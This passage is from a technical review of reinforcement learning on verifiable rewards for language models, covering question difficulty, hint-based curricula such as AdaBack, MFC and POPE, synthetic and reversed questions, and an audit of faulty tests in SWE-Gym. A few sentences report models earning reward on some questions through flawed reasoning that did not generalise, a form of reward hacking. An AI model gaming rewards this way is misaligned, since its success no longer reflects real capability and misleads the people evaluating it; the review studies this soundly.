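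Chen and colleagues then compared gradients, the directions in which correct rollouts would move the model's parameters. They sampled 1,000 rollouts for each of 100 questions per group, kept the correct ones and averaged their gradients for each question. If two questions have similar gradients, progress on one should help with the other. Easy questions had very similar gradients. Unlearnable questions had low similarity to every group, including their own, so training on the rest of the pool would help little with them. Many of their correct rollouts also relied on incoherent or wrong reasoning. Rewriting the questions and training in order of difficulty did not fix the problem, but extensive further training before reinforcement learning did raise the similarity. They concluded that the model represents these questions badly and that reinforcement learning can hardly repair this.

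Chakma and colleagues' reanalysis weakens that conclusion. They found that the questions labelled "unlearnable" do improve, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones, so most of them would be better described as slow to learn. A question that starts at a pass rate of 2% and improves this slowly can easily still be below 10% when training stops.

They also found that much of the difference in gradient similarity came from unequal sample sizes. The similarity for learnable questions was 2.327 times that for unlearnable ones in the original comparison, but 1.539 times when sample counts were matched.

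A gradient averaged over a few rollouts is noisy, and noise makes two gradients look less alike. Out of 1,000 rollouts, a question with a 1% pass rate supplies about 10 correct ones, and a question with an 8% pass rate supplies about 80. Suppose the random part of one rollout's gradient has 50 times the squared length of the part the question's rollouts share. Averaging 10 rollouts would then shrink the measured similarity to 41% of its true value, and averaging 80 would shrink it to 78%. The easier question would appear almost twice as similar to the rest of the pool even if the two questions' true similarities were equal.

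Matching the samples removed more than half of the excess, but the remaining ratio of 1.539 is still well above 1, so there is a real difference to explain. Rollouts that were rewarded despite bad reasoning could explain some of it. Chen and colleagues note that with longer training, the reward on some unlearnable questions rose sharply while accuracy on new problems fell. This looks much like what happened with the harmful single questions, where the model found a way to earn the reward that didn't help on other questions.

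### How far to raise the difficulty

Even among questions that the model sometimes solves, harder ones seem to help only up to a point. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. The current policy attempted each question eight times, and the question counted towards the update only if the number of successes fell within a set range. In the staged version, the range began at 5–7 successes and moved down by one whenever progress stopped, first to 4–6, then 3–5, and so on. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs.

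| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All questions | 64.4% |
| All questions, ordered once from easy to hard | 65.2% |
| 3 to 5 successes throughout | 64.5% |
| Staged, down to 2 to 4 successes | 65.9% |
| Staged, then 100 more updates at 1 to 3 successes | 64.1% |

Moving one step beyond medium difficulty helped in all three runs, and the next step hurt in all three. The differences are small. The 1.4-point lead over constant medium difficulty is about 19 of the 1,319 test problems, and in two of the runs the staged method beat the simple easy-to-hard order by only three and five problems. However, the comparison favoured the simpler methods, because Li and colleagues reported the best test score each simpler method reached at any point, while the staged method's checkpoint had to be chosen without using the test.

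The drop in the last row may not be entirely due to difficulty. The model had already stopped improving at 2 to 4 successes, and further training on questions of any difficulty could have lowered its score. A run that spent those 100 updates on medium questions would have helped separate the two explanations. The experiment also did not test questions that the model never solves, because even the hardest range required at least one success in eight.

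Cai and colleagues train on much harder questions. Their method runs three rounds of training and remeasures difficulty before each one. It sorts questions by whether the first correct answer appears on the first attempt, by the 8th, by the 32nd, by the 256th, or not at all. How much harder the questions get each round depends on what the current model can do. If unsolved questions dominate the pool, the method keeps easier ones in the training set so that enough groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Once the model has mastered most of the easier questions, the method concentrates on those that take more than 32 attempts.

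In each round, before reinforcement learning, the model is also trained on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 questions, 10 that it rarely solves and 10 that are slightly too hard for it. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, but they failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

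These results do not isolate the effect of the curriculum, because the ordinary runs had no worked solutions. On MATH-500, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt accuracy from 17.7% to 24.0%, and the full method raised it to 63.9%. A difference that large suggests the worked solutions taught the model something basic, such as how to present an answer. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR scored higher than the full method on the same measure, at 46.2% against 34.4%. Isolating the effect of the order of difficulty would require a version with the worked solutions but randomly chosen questions.

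### Why the results differ

The main studies used the word "hard" for quite different sets of questions.

| Study | What counted as hard | Rollouts per question in training | Effect of hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues | Lowest tenth by pass rate, from 5 or 10 attempts | 8 | Best of four sets |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | No success in 8 attempts | 8 | Little or no gain |
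| Wu and colleagues | Lowest success in 16 attempts | 7 | Worse than discarding them |
| Yadav and colleagues | Levels 4 and 5, as rated by people | 4 | Harmful below 3 billion parameters |
| Li and colleagues | 2 to 4 successes in 8, then 1 to 3 | 8 | Helpful, then harmful |

Differences in the real pass rates explain most of the conflict between the first two rows. On grade-school problems, the hardest tenth gave groups with both right and wrong answers in 30% to 55% of steps, depending on the model, so those questions had low but nonzero pass rates, or soon acquired them. Five failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate as high as 45%. On competition problems, a small model mostly could not solve the questions it had failed eight times. Both results fit the view that a question is useful when the model sometimes solves it, and both indicate that questions the model always solves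 are a poor choice.

Some disagreement remains about how low the pass rate should go. Li and colleagues got their best results with questions the model solved 2 to 4 times in eight (25% to 50%), which is close to the 30% to 70% range that worked best for Bae and colleagues. Pikus and colleagues' success with the hardest tenth of questions on GSM8K does not contradict this, since they never tested a set whose pass rate stayed near 50% during training. No experiment here shows that a 5% pass rate is better than a 40% one.

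Model size explains some of the differences, but its effect depends on how a study measures difficulty. When people assign the difficulty levels, the same questions are easier for a larger model, so the harm that Yadav and colleagues measured shrinks as the model grows. When the hard set consists of questions the model itself fails, a larger model trains on harder questions. In the MATH experiment, training on never-solved questions produced scores 6 points lower than training on sometimes-solved ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 12 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model is therefore not necessarily better at learning from the questions it fails.

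Wrong answer keys may add to the problem as models improve. Suppose 75 of the 7,500 training questions in MATH had wrong keys that no model's answer matched. If a model failed 1,500 questions on all eight attempts, the faulty ones would make up 5% of its hard set. For a better model that failed only 300, they would make up 25%. None of these studies counted the faulty questions in its hard set, so it is unknown how much of the harm they cause.

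These comparisons are also limited because they all used groups of four to eight rollouts. Questions that are useless with eight rollouts may be worth training on with many more. *GLM-4.5* did find further gains from training on questions with no success in eight attempts, but it used only questions known to be solvable.

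## How can a sound but unsolved question be made learnable?

When every rollout on a sound question fails, developers usually make the question easier for a while. They put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, reward the policy for reaching the answer from there, and show less of the solution as the policy improves.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument for why revealing part of a solution should work. If a solution has n steps and the policy gets each one right with independent probability p, it completes the solution with probability p^n. For ten steps at 50% each, that is about 1 in 1,000. If the prompt supplies the first five steps, the chance rises to 1 in 32, and a group of eight rollouts contains a success about 22% of the time. If it supplies nine, the chance is 1 in 2. A policy that learns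 the last step, then the last two, and so on, faces ten short searches instead of one long one. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but a hint still shortens the part that the policy has to find by luck.

### What hints do to 147 unsolved questions

Zhu and Han tested this on the 147 questions, out of 2,000, that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts. They first checked whether ordinary training would be enough by running GRPO on all 2,000 questions for 1,200 steps and regularly giving the model eight new attempts at each of the 147. The share it solved at least once rose to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and then levelled off. At the end, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than 75% of them, although each question had come up about 77 times in training.

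They then had a teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a step-by-step solution to each question. A hint is the first few steps of that solution. For the bag question, the four steps might be to count 36 balls, state that the probability is the number of red balls divided by the total, write 12/36 and reduce it to 1/3. A hint made of the first quarter of that solution gives the policy only the total of 36 balls. They prompt the policy to use the hint as a reference but to write out the whole solution in its own words.

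| Share of the teacher's steps shown | Questions solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

The 2.2% without help corresponds to an average pass rate of roughly 0.3%. The rise to 34.0% with a quarter of a solution is the most useful result, because most of the work is usually still left to do. The 85.4% with a complete solution is less impressive because the solution normally contains the answer, which the policy can copy. Eleven of the 147 solutions reached a wrong answer, which could account for about half of the remaining failures.

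### Two rules for withdrawing the hints

Zhu and Han dropped those 11 questions and, of the remaining 136, trained on the 128 with the shortest text. They compared their rule for withdrawing hints, Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), with Amani and colleagues' rule, AdaBack. Both rules keep a separate record for each question and update it after each group of rollouts. The table describes Zhu and Han's adaptation of AdaBack, which cuts solutions only between steps, whereas the original can cut them at any word.

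| | AdaBack | MFC |
|---|---|---|
| Record for each question | A lower and an upper limit on the number of steps shown | An upper limit only |
| First visit | Half the steps | A random number, from none to all |
| Later visits | A random number between the limits | A random number from none to the upper limit |
| At least half the rollouts succeed | The upper limit drops to the number just shown, and the lower limit returns to zero | The upper limit drops to the number just shown |
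| Fewer than half succeed | The lower limit rises to the number just shown | No change |

Suppose a solution has four steps. If AdaBack shows two of them and only one rollout in eight succeeds, the next hint will have two to four steps. If it then shows three and five rollouts succeed, the next hint will have zero to three steps. In effect, AdaBack searches for the hint length at which the policy succeeds about half the time. After the same failure with two steps, MFC would still draw a hint length from zero to four. After the success with three, it would draw from zero to three and never show all four steps again.

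The reasoning behind MFC is that a failure is weak evidence about what the policy will be able to do a hundred steps later, while a success shows that less help can be enough. But a lucky success has a permanent effect. A policy with a 10% pass rate gets at least four successes in eight about once in 200 groups, and each question came up 1,200 times in this experiment. So over a long run, the upper limit will often fall to zero before the policy can reliably solve the question. This probably does little harm, since at a 10% pass rate more than half of all groups contain both successes and failures.

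### Results with 128 questions and with 2,000

All the runs in the table lasted 1,200 training steps, with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. The "fixed mixture" includes each question at five hint levels, from no steps to all of them, throughout the run. The first two columns are averages over nine benchmarks, seven in mathematics and two in science. The third column is single-attempt accuracy on 22 new questions that the 1.7-billion-parameter model had also failed 64 times.

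| Training | Average, 1.7B model | Average, 0.6B model | 22 unsolved questions, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
| GRPO, 2,000 questions, no hints | 44.3 | 31.3 | 23.9 |
| Fixed mixture, 128 questions | 45.2 | 30.6 | 25.6 |
| AdaBack, 128 questions | 45.8 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| MFC, 128 questions | 47.3 | 34.0 | 31.8 |

MFC's advantage was larger with many attempts. On the 90 problems of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 57.8% within 256 attempts before training and 60.0% after GRPO. After MFC it solved 70.0%, nine more problems than after GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy on the two large mathematics tests, which have 200 and 500 questions, was slightly lower with MFC than with GRPO. About four fifths of MFC's lead in the nine-benchmark average comes from the 22 unsolved questions and the three AIME exams, where one or two problems can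 change a score by several points.

Zhu and Han describe the result as a sixteenfold gain in data efficiency, but the gain is only in the number of distinct questions used for training. The runs used the same number of rollouts, so each of the 128 questions came up about 16 times as often. Finding those questions also took 64 attempts at each of the 2,000 questions, and all 2,000 needed reference answers. A developer who already has 2,000 checked questions therefore doesn't save any checking or computation by training on 128 of them.

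The comparison also changes both the choice of questions and the use of hints from a much stronger model. Hints might have worked equally well on 128 questions that the model sometimes solves, but the experiment has no such run. It does rule out the simpler explanation that the model merely copied its teacher. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model directly on the teacher's complete solutions to the same 128 questions raised its average by only 3.0 points, compared with 10.5 for MFC.

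### The cost of training with hints

Hints create a mismatch. The policy practises on prompts that contain part of a solution, but in a test it sees only the question. Zhu and Han write the effect of one small training step on unaided performance as a weighted sum:

change ≈ M × (effect of prompts without hints) + (1 − M) × (effect of prompts with hints)

M is the share of training prompts that have no hint. Training on prompts without hints improves unaided performance on average, if they are a fair sample of the questions and some rollouts succeed. Training on hinted prompts may help, do nothing or do harm, for example if the policy learns to rely on the teacher's steps. A developer therefore wants M to be high, but at the start nearly every unaided rollout fails and produces no update. Starting with a low M and raising it gradually can provide early updates while still moving training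 towards prompts without hints.

By the end of training, about 60% of MFC's prompts had no hint, compared with about 40% for AdaBack, whose share stopped rising around step 800. This fits the difference in their scores, although the formal argument does not fully cover MFC, because its prompts without hints come disproportionately from questions whose limit has already fallen. AdaBack reserves a small fixed share of visits for prompts without hints, and these represent all the questions.

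A high M does not seem to be essential. *QuestA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put the first half of a solution into every training prompt and never withdrew it. It used 26,000 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in eight attempts. After training, the stronger of its two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 67.1% on AIME 2024 without hints, up 5.3 points, and 59.5% on AIME 2025, up 10.0. These gains are over the starting model, so they include whatever further training without hints would have achieved. Coverage rose modestly, with the trained models solving one or two more problems on each exam than before when given 32 attempts per problem.

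### Where hints help and where they do not

Amani and colleagues built an artificial task to show that withdrawing hints can succeed where other training fails. The model reads 16 bits (zeros and ones) and writes 16 pairs of bits. It may choose the first bit of each pair freely. The second must record whether the number of ones among that first bit, the matching input bit and the last bit of the previous pair is odd or even. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so a random answer is correct about once in 65,536 attempts.

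A 1-billion-parameter Llama model first learned the format, but not the rule, from 1,024 worked examples. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it then never earned more than the small reward for correct format. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 iterations. R3, an earlier method that trains on a fixed mixture of hint lengths, reached only 80% of the full reward after more than 16,000 iterations.

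On real mathematics problems, the choice of rule mattered much less. AdaBack beat R3 by 1.0 to 2.4 points on DeepScaleR, the hardest of three datasets, but R3 was slightly better on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Hints helped most clearly when Amani and colleagues joined pairs of GSM8K problems into longer ones. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.2% with AdaBack, 42.7% with supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and zero with reinforcement learning alone. AdaBack did not help when a model could solve nearly all the training questions within a few hundred steps, as an instruction-tuned Llama model did on MATH.

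Dataset size is another limit. AdaBack learns how much help a question needs by visiting it repeatedly, but in a very large dataset most questions come up only a few times, so it has to rely on averages over the whole dataset. MFC would have the same problem, since its record changes only when a question comes up.

### Why more exploration is not enough

A developer without worked solutions might try to make the policy explore more. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on problems the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

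They first added an entropy bonus, a reward for being less certain of the next token. Entropy soon rose out of control, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. They also loosened GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, so that a rare success could have more effect. Entropy rose again, and the model solved no more problems. They argue that one update cannot make a long and improbable solution likely. The update instead raises the probability of some of the solution's tokens, such as "Wait", which many continuations could plausibly follow, and makes the policy less sure of its usual choices. After many such updates, the model produces random text instead of new ideas.

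Training for pass@k, which rewards a group of rollouts if at least one succeeds, did worse than ordinary training, and larger values of k did worse still. This objective gives failed rollouts some of the credit to encourage variety. Under the formula Qu and colleagues use, if one rollout in eight succeeds and k is 4, each failure gets 43% as much reward as the success. If k is 8, all eight get the same reward, which leaves no signal because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. If none succeeds, no rollout gets any reward.

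### What easy questions do to hard ones

Skills learned on easy questions may also carry over to hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained on 256 hard questions, with and without easier ones that the model solved about 30% of the time. They also ran each version with POPE, their own method, which adds a copy of each hard question with a hint. The table gives percentage accuracy without hints. HMMT is a mathematics tournament that is usually harder than the AIME.

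| Training questions | Hard questions, pass@1 | Hard questions, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
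| Hard and about 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Adding 1,000 easy questions to the training pool cut single-attempt accuracy on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on questions that already earn rewards at the expense of those that earn none. Dilution may explain some of the drop, since hard questions make up only a fifth of the larger pool, but probably not all of it. With POPE, hard questions without hints were an even smaller share of the prompts, yet accuracy stayed at 14.0%.

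A smaller experiment paired one hard training question with one easy one. An unrelated easy question greatly slowed progress on the hard one. A related one did less harm, though the paper says in one place that it helped slightly and in another that it hindered progress.

In the second row of the table, ordinary training on the hard questions alone raised accuracy from 0.6% to 13.6%, so rare successes were enough to start learning on some of them. It is therefore unclear how Zhu and Han's 147 questions would have fared if the model had trained on them alone. Over 90% of the questions in their ordinary run were ones the model could sometimes solve, and training on those may have hindered learning on the rest. A run without hints on the 128 unsolved questions would have shown how much of the improvement depended on a teacher.

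The first two columns measure success on questions used in training, so they partly reflect how well the policy fitted those questions. On new problems, easy questions helped more than hints. They raised the AIME score from 49.6% to 61.9%, and POPE then added only 0.1 points. On the harder HMMT problems, POPE added 3.4 points to the same mixture. Hints therefore seem most useful for problems near the limit of a model's ability, and they work well alongside easier questions.

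### How guided practice carries over

POPE chooses its hints once, before training. It tries several evenly spaced cut-off points in a human-written or other reference solution and keeps the shortest opening from which the starting model solves the problem at least once. Half of the hard prompts in training then include the hint. Unlike AdaBack and MFC, POPE never shortens the hint.

A policy can learn to solve the original question even when training always uses the same hint. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the hint getting the policy past a difficult beginning, to a point from which it can reach the answer. Training then teaches it the remaining steps, so without the hint it only has to reach some point near that one. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so guided rollouts also cover steps closer to the start of the problem.

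To test this, they told the policy not to repeat, paraphrase or mention any of the hint. It became better at questions with hints but worse at the same questions without them, as the explanation predicts. An instruction to restate the hint, like the one in Zhu and Han's prompt, may therefore help the policy learn to answer questions without hints.

Supervised training on the full text of the same solutions worked badly. Single-attempt accuracy on the hard questions was only 2.0%, and the AIME 2025 score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are short and skip steps that the model normally writes out, so copying them can disrupt how it reasons.

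*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses worked solutions, but rewards single steps. The policy is given the question and the expert's steps so far, reasons about what to do, and writes the next step. A program then scores how closely the wording matches the expert's step. Because the score is graded, rollouts can receive different scores even when none would have reached the answer. However, a valid step that uses a different method may score lower than one that only resembles the expert's wording.

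### Remedies that need no worked solution

Sundaram and colleagues tried to make progress with only reference answers. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one as teacher and one as student. The teacher invents questions with answers. The teacher never sees the hard questions, each of which the model has failed in all 128 attempts.

In SOAR, the teacher writes several sets of 64 questions. For each set, four copies of the student train for at least ten steps and then attempt a sample of the hard questions. The teacher's reward is the copies' average improvement over the student before this training. When the improvements become large enough, a trained copy replaces the old student, and SOAR saves the questions that trained it.

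Sundaram and colleagues then trained a new student on the saved questions and hard questions from MATH. Within 32 attempts, it solved about 19% of hard questions it had not trained on, compared with 9.6% after training on the hard MATH questions alone. Training on those alone with four times as many rollouts added only 2.8 points. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, the gain from SOAR was 4.2 points.

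Of the invented questions, 63% were well posed, but only 33% had a fully correct answer. A teacher rewarded for writing questions of moderate difficulty produced correct answers more often (55%), but its questions were less useful, probably because they were much less varied. The ability to invent a good exercise therefore seems partly separate from the ability to solve it.

These results also show that easier questions can help with unsolved ones, which seems to conflict with POPE's results. The results may differ because Sundaram and colleagues tested on new hard questions, while Qu and colleagues found the damage on the hard questions in the training set. On MATH, SOAR's student also trained on the invented questions before the hard ones, so the two sets did not compete.

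SOAR is hard to justify when real exercises are available. Its questions produced about 75% of the gain from adding the full MATH training set, and 128 real questions worked about as well as that full set. SOAR also takes a lot of compute. A run of 200 rounds requires at least 8,000 steps of student training if the teacher proposes one set of questions per round, and proportionally more if it proposes several.

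Turning a question around takes fewer resources. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* replaces one number in a failed question with an unknown, supplies the original answer and asks for the missing number. The bag question becomes "A bag holds x red balls and 24 blue ones, and the probability of drawing red is 1/3. What is x?" The new reference answer is 12. Each number in the original can produce two versions with different wording.

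The researchers reversed MATH questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight attempts. Training on the reversed questions gave an average of 36.9 on five benchmarks, compared with 30.9 for the originals and 36.7 for the full training set. Three AIME problems account for 2 of the 6 points gained over the originals. The experiment did not test whether the model could solve the original questions afterwards. Training on questions from the same dataset that the model sometimes solved had given a slightly higher average without any rewriting.

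Reversing a sound question, by giving its answer and asking for one of its original numbers, can also leave it with more than one correct answer. For example, 100 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, but so do many other numbers. A developer would need to check that the missing number has only one possible value.

### When the teacher fails too

The remedies differ most in what they require when no available model can solve the question.

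| Remedy | Needed for each question | Extra computing | If the teacher cannot solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFC | A solution in separate steps | One teacher solution per question | Zhu and Han drop the question |
| AdaBack | Any worked solution | Little beyond GRPO | A solution from the dataset will do |
| POPE | A human-written or other reference solution | Attempts with several hint lengths before training | A human-written solution will do |
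| QuestA | The final write-up of a solution | Eight attempts per question to select the pool | Another source has to supply the solution |
| Step-wise rewards | An expert solution in separate steps | A group of rollouts for each step | Another expert has to supply the solution |
| SOAR | A reference answer | Thousands of short student training steps | No effect, since the teacher never attempts it |
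| Reversed questions | A reference answer and a number to hide | Up to two new questions per number | No effect, since no teacher is involved |

A question can often still be made learnable when the teacher fails to solve it. The 11 questions that Zhu and Han dropped all had published solutions that passed the verifier, and these could have supplied the hints. When there is no published solution, a stronger model can coach the teacher, as in PROOF-Gen, but this still requires a person or model that can solve the problem.

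Even a correct solution may not be enough to make a question learnable. When no hint length produces a success, POPE uses a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution as the hint, in the hope that the policy will improve during training. Qu and colleagues expect hints to fail when a model lacks the knowledge to understand them, and suggest it may then need to learn from the solution directly.

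SOAR and reversed questions need no solution, but they depend entirely on the reference answers. If the key to the bag question wrongly gives 1/2, the reversed question states a probability of 1/2 and its reference answer is still 12 red balls, although the correct answer would now be 24. Hints can also lead the policy towards a wrong key. A developer therefore needs some evidence that the unsolved question is sound before using compute on any of these remedies.

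## How many unsolved questions are broken, and how can they be found?

Failed questions are more likely to be defective than the rest of the pool, because a model fails defective questions more often than sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 10% of a pool of 2,000 questions is defective. The policy fails all eight attempts at 90% of the defective questions and 15% of the sound ones. A teacher then tries the questions the policy never solved, and fails 90% of the defective ones and 30% of the sound ones.

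| Questions | Defective | Sound | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| The policy never solves them | 180 | 270 | 40% |
| The teacher fails them too | 162 | 81 | 67% |

The result depends on the ratio of the failure rates. The pool starts with one defective question for every nine sound ones. The policy is six times as likely to fail a defective question as a sound one (0.9 / 0.15), so the ratio among the questions it fails is 6:9, or 40% defective. The teacher is three times as likely to fail a defective one (0.9 / 0.3), which raises the ratio to 18:9, or 67% defective, among the questions both fail. More attempts by the policy can have a similar effect. If 64 attempts left only 5% of the sound questions unsolved, but still 90% of the defective ones, two thirds of the unsolved questions would be defective before any teacher tried them. A teacher that closely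 resembles the policy adds less information, since it will fail many of the same sound questions.

### The SWE-Gym audit

The most thorough measurement comes from programming. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks. Each task pairs a code repository and an issue (a bug report or feature request) with hidden tests, taken from the change that resolved the issue. The usual check confirms that the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. This proves that the reference fix can earn the reward, but other correct fixes may still fail the tests.

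After removing duplicates and unusable ones, Zhang and colleagues had 2,265 tasks left. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated whether each assertion (a single check within a test) that a fix must turn from failing to passing might reject a fix that does what the issue asks. The models saw the issue, the tests, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not how often any model had solved the task.

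A suspicion counted only if running the tests confirmed it. For each flagged assertion, two coding agents, one based on each model, each wrote a "witness", an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the suspect detail. The task received a false-negative verdict if the assertion rejected a witness that the agent who wrote it considered a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the ratings disagreed or were uncertain, each model also reviewed the other's witness and the two debated the case. This extra review cleared 171 of those tasks.

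According to the issue in one task, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise a particular error. The hidden test also requires an exact error message, which isn't in the issue. Both witnesses raised the right error but failed because their message was different.

The models judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that was not requested in the issue. Unstated function names or other interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

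Zhang and colleagues then compared the verdicts with the results of Qwen3.5-9B, which had attempted each task eight times. The first three rows of the table cover a sample of 512 tasks, 77 of which the model never solved. The last row uses labels that human annotators made for another study, which cover most of the 1,413 tasks the sample came from.

| What counts as defective | Never-solved tasks | Sometimes-solved tasks |
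|---|---|---|
| False-negative verdict that no repair resolved | 74% | 20% |
| The same, with both models confirming the verdict | 68% | 13% |
| The first row plus tasks that were later repaired | 83% | 28% |
| Human labels for tests or fixes that go beyond the issue | 61% | 21% |

In the full pool of 1,413 tasks, 71% of the never-solved tasks and 18% of the others were defective under the first definition. These figures imply that about 47% of the pool was defective, and that defective tasks went unsolved 2.8 times as often as the others. A failure is therefore weaker evidence of a defect here than in the invented example, but the base rate of defects is much higher. Further attempts strengthened the evidence, as Bayes' rule predicts. Zhang and colleagues gave the model 16 more attempts at each never-solved task, with a larger budget per attempt. Of the tasks it still failed, 79% were defective,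 compared with 34% of those it solved at least once.

Two of the researchers also labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with the audit on all eight flagged assertions from never-solved tasks, but on only 25 of 37 from sometimes-solved tasks, so the 20% figure may be too high. Reducing it in the same proportion would give about 13%, the same as when both models had to confirm, and would widen the gap between the two groups.

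Repairing tasks was another way to test whether they were broken. Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing requirement to the issue, and the model being trained tried again. On 154 repaired tasks, its successes out of eight attempts rose by an average of 2.1, while 92 unedited tasks showed no change. In the error-message task, adding one sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. However, some of the gain may come from extra help in the repairs. One repair had to name the function that the test calls, which also told the model where to make the fix.

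### Training on the audited tasks

To test whether the audit improves training, Zhang and colleagues built several sets of 512 tasks. One contained original tasks and another audited tasks of matched difficulty. A third replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with sometimes-solved ones, as a filter on pass rates would. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set three times, using GRPO for 80 steps with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. The table gives average single-attempt success on two benchmarks of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

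| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Training on audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. The differences are small, and results from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but every audited run had a larger average gain than every original run.

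The result for the filtered set depends heavily on one poor run. Without that run, the filtered set gains 2.3 points, more than the original set but less than the audited one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that filtering cannot replace an audit than that filtering is useless. It also provides little evidence about repairs, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue. Most of the audited set's gain must come from replacing defective tasks with others.

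The difference appeared late in training. On 100 tasks set aside for choosing the best checkpoint, the model trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80. The model trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. The table uses each run's best checkpoint, so a developer who trained for all 80 steps would probably see a larger gap.

### Why dropping unsolved tasks is not enough

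GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successful and failed attempts, and most defective tasks that produce such groups are sometimes solved. The table shows the results for the defective tasks across the three runs on the original set.

| Defective tasks | Number | Share of the training set | Share of all mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 57 | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved | 85 | 16.6% | 19.5% |

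Dropping the never-solved tasks removed 40% of the defective tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that defective tasks produced. Defective tasks that were sometimes solved still produced 19.9% of the mixed groups in the filtered set. The filter cut the share of groups with no success from 20.7% to 8.3%, so it saved computation without making the rewards more accurate.

One surviving task asked for a warning that a way of passing data to a function would stop working. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because their wording differed. GRPO then reinforced a phrase the model had memorized or guessed over equally good fixes.

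To measure how often suspect assertions alone caused a failure, Zhang and colleagues disabled them and reran the tests on rollouts that had earned no reward. They could do this fully for 20 defective tasks that the model sometimes solved, and 30% of the failed rollouts on those tasks then passed. About half of the mixed groups on these tasks contained at least one such rollout, and in those groups the update had penalized a fix whose only recorded fault was failing a suspect assertion.

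For ordinary GRPO, a developer who can audit only part of a pool would probably do better to start with the sometimes-solved tasks, even though the never-solved ones are more likely to be defective. In the three runs, defective tasks produced about 1.06 mixed groups for every sometimes-solved task in the set, but only 0.27 for every never-solved one, so auditing the sometimes-solved tasks would remove about four times as many misleading groups per task checked.

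Auditing never-solved tasks has a different benefit, because it leaves sound tasks that the policy can learn from. During training, the policy earned a reward in 7.6% of rollouts on audited never-solved tasks, compared with 0.8% on defective ones. The audited tasks also supplied 6.9% of their set's mixed groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. Zhang and colleagues cannot say how much of the improved score came from this and how much from removing misleading rewards. The order of priority changes if a developer plans to use hints, because a hint can make a defective task produce rewards it would otherwise almost never produce.

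### Tests that accept wrong fixes

The same audit also checked for false positives. Both models labelled 1,854 distinct fixes that had passed the tests of audited tasks. A fix counted as a false positive only if both models labelled it wrong and a counterexample script confirmed that it had broken something that worked before. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference fix, but a different output on the suspect fix.

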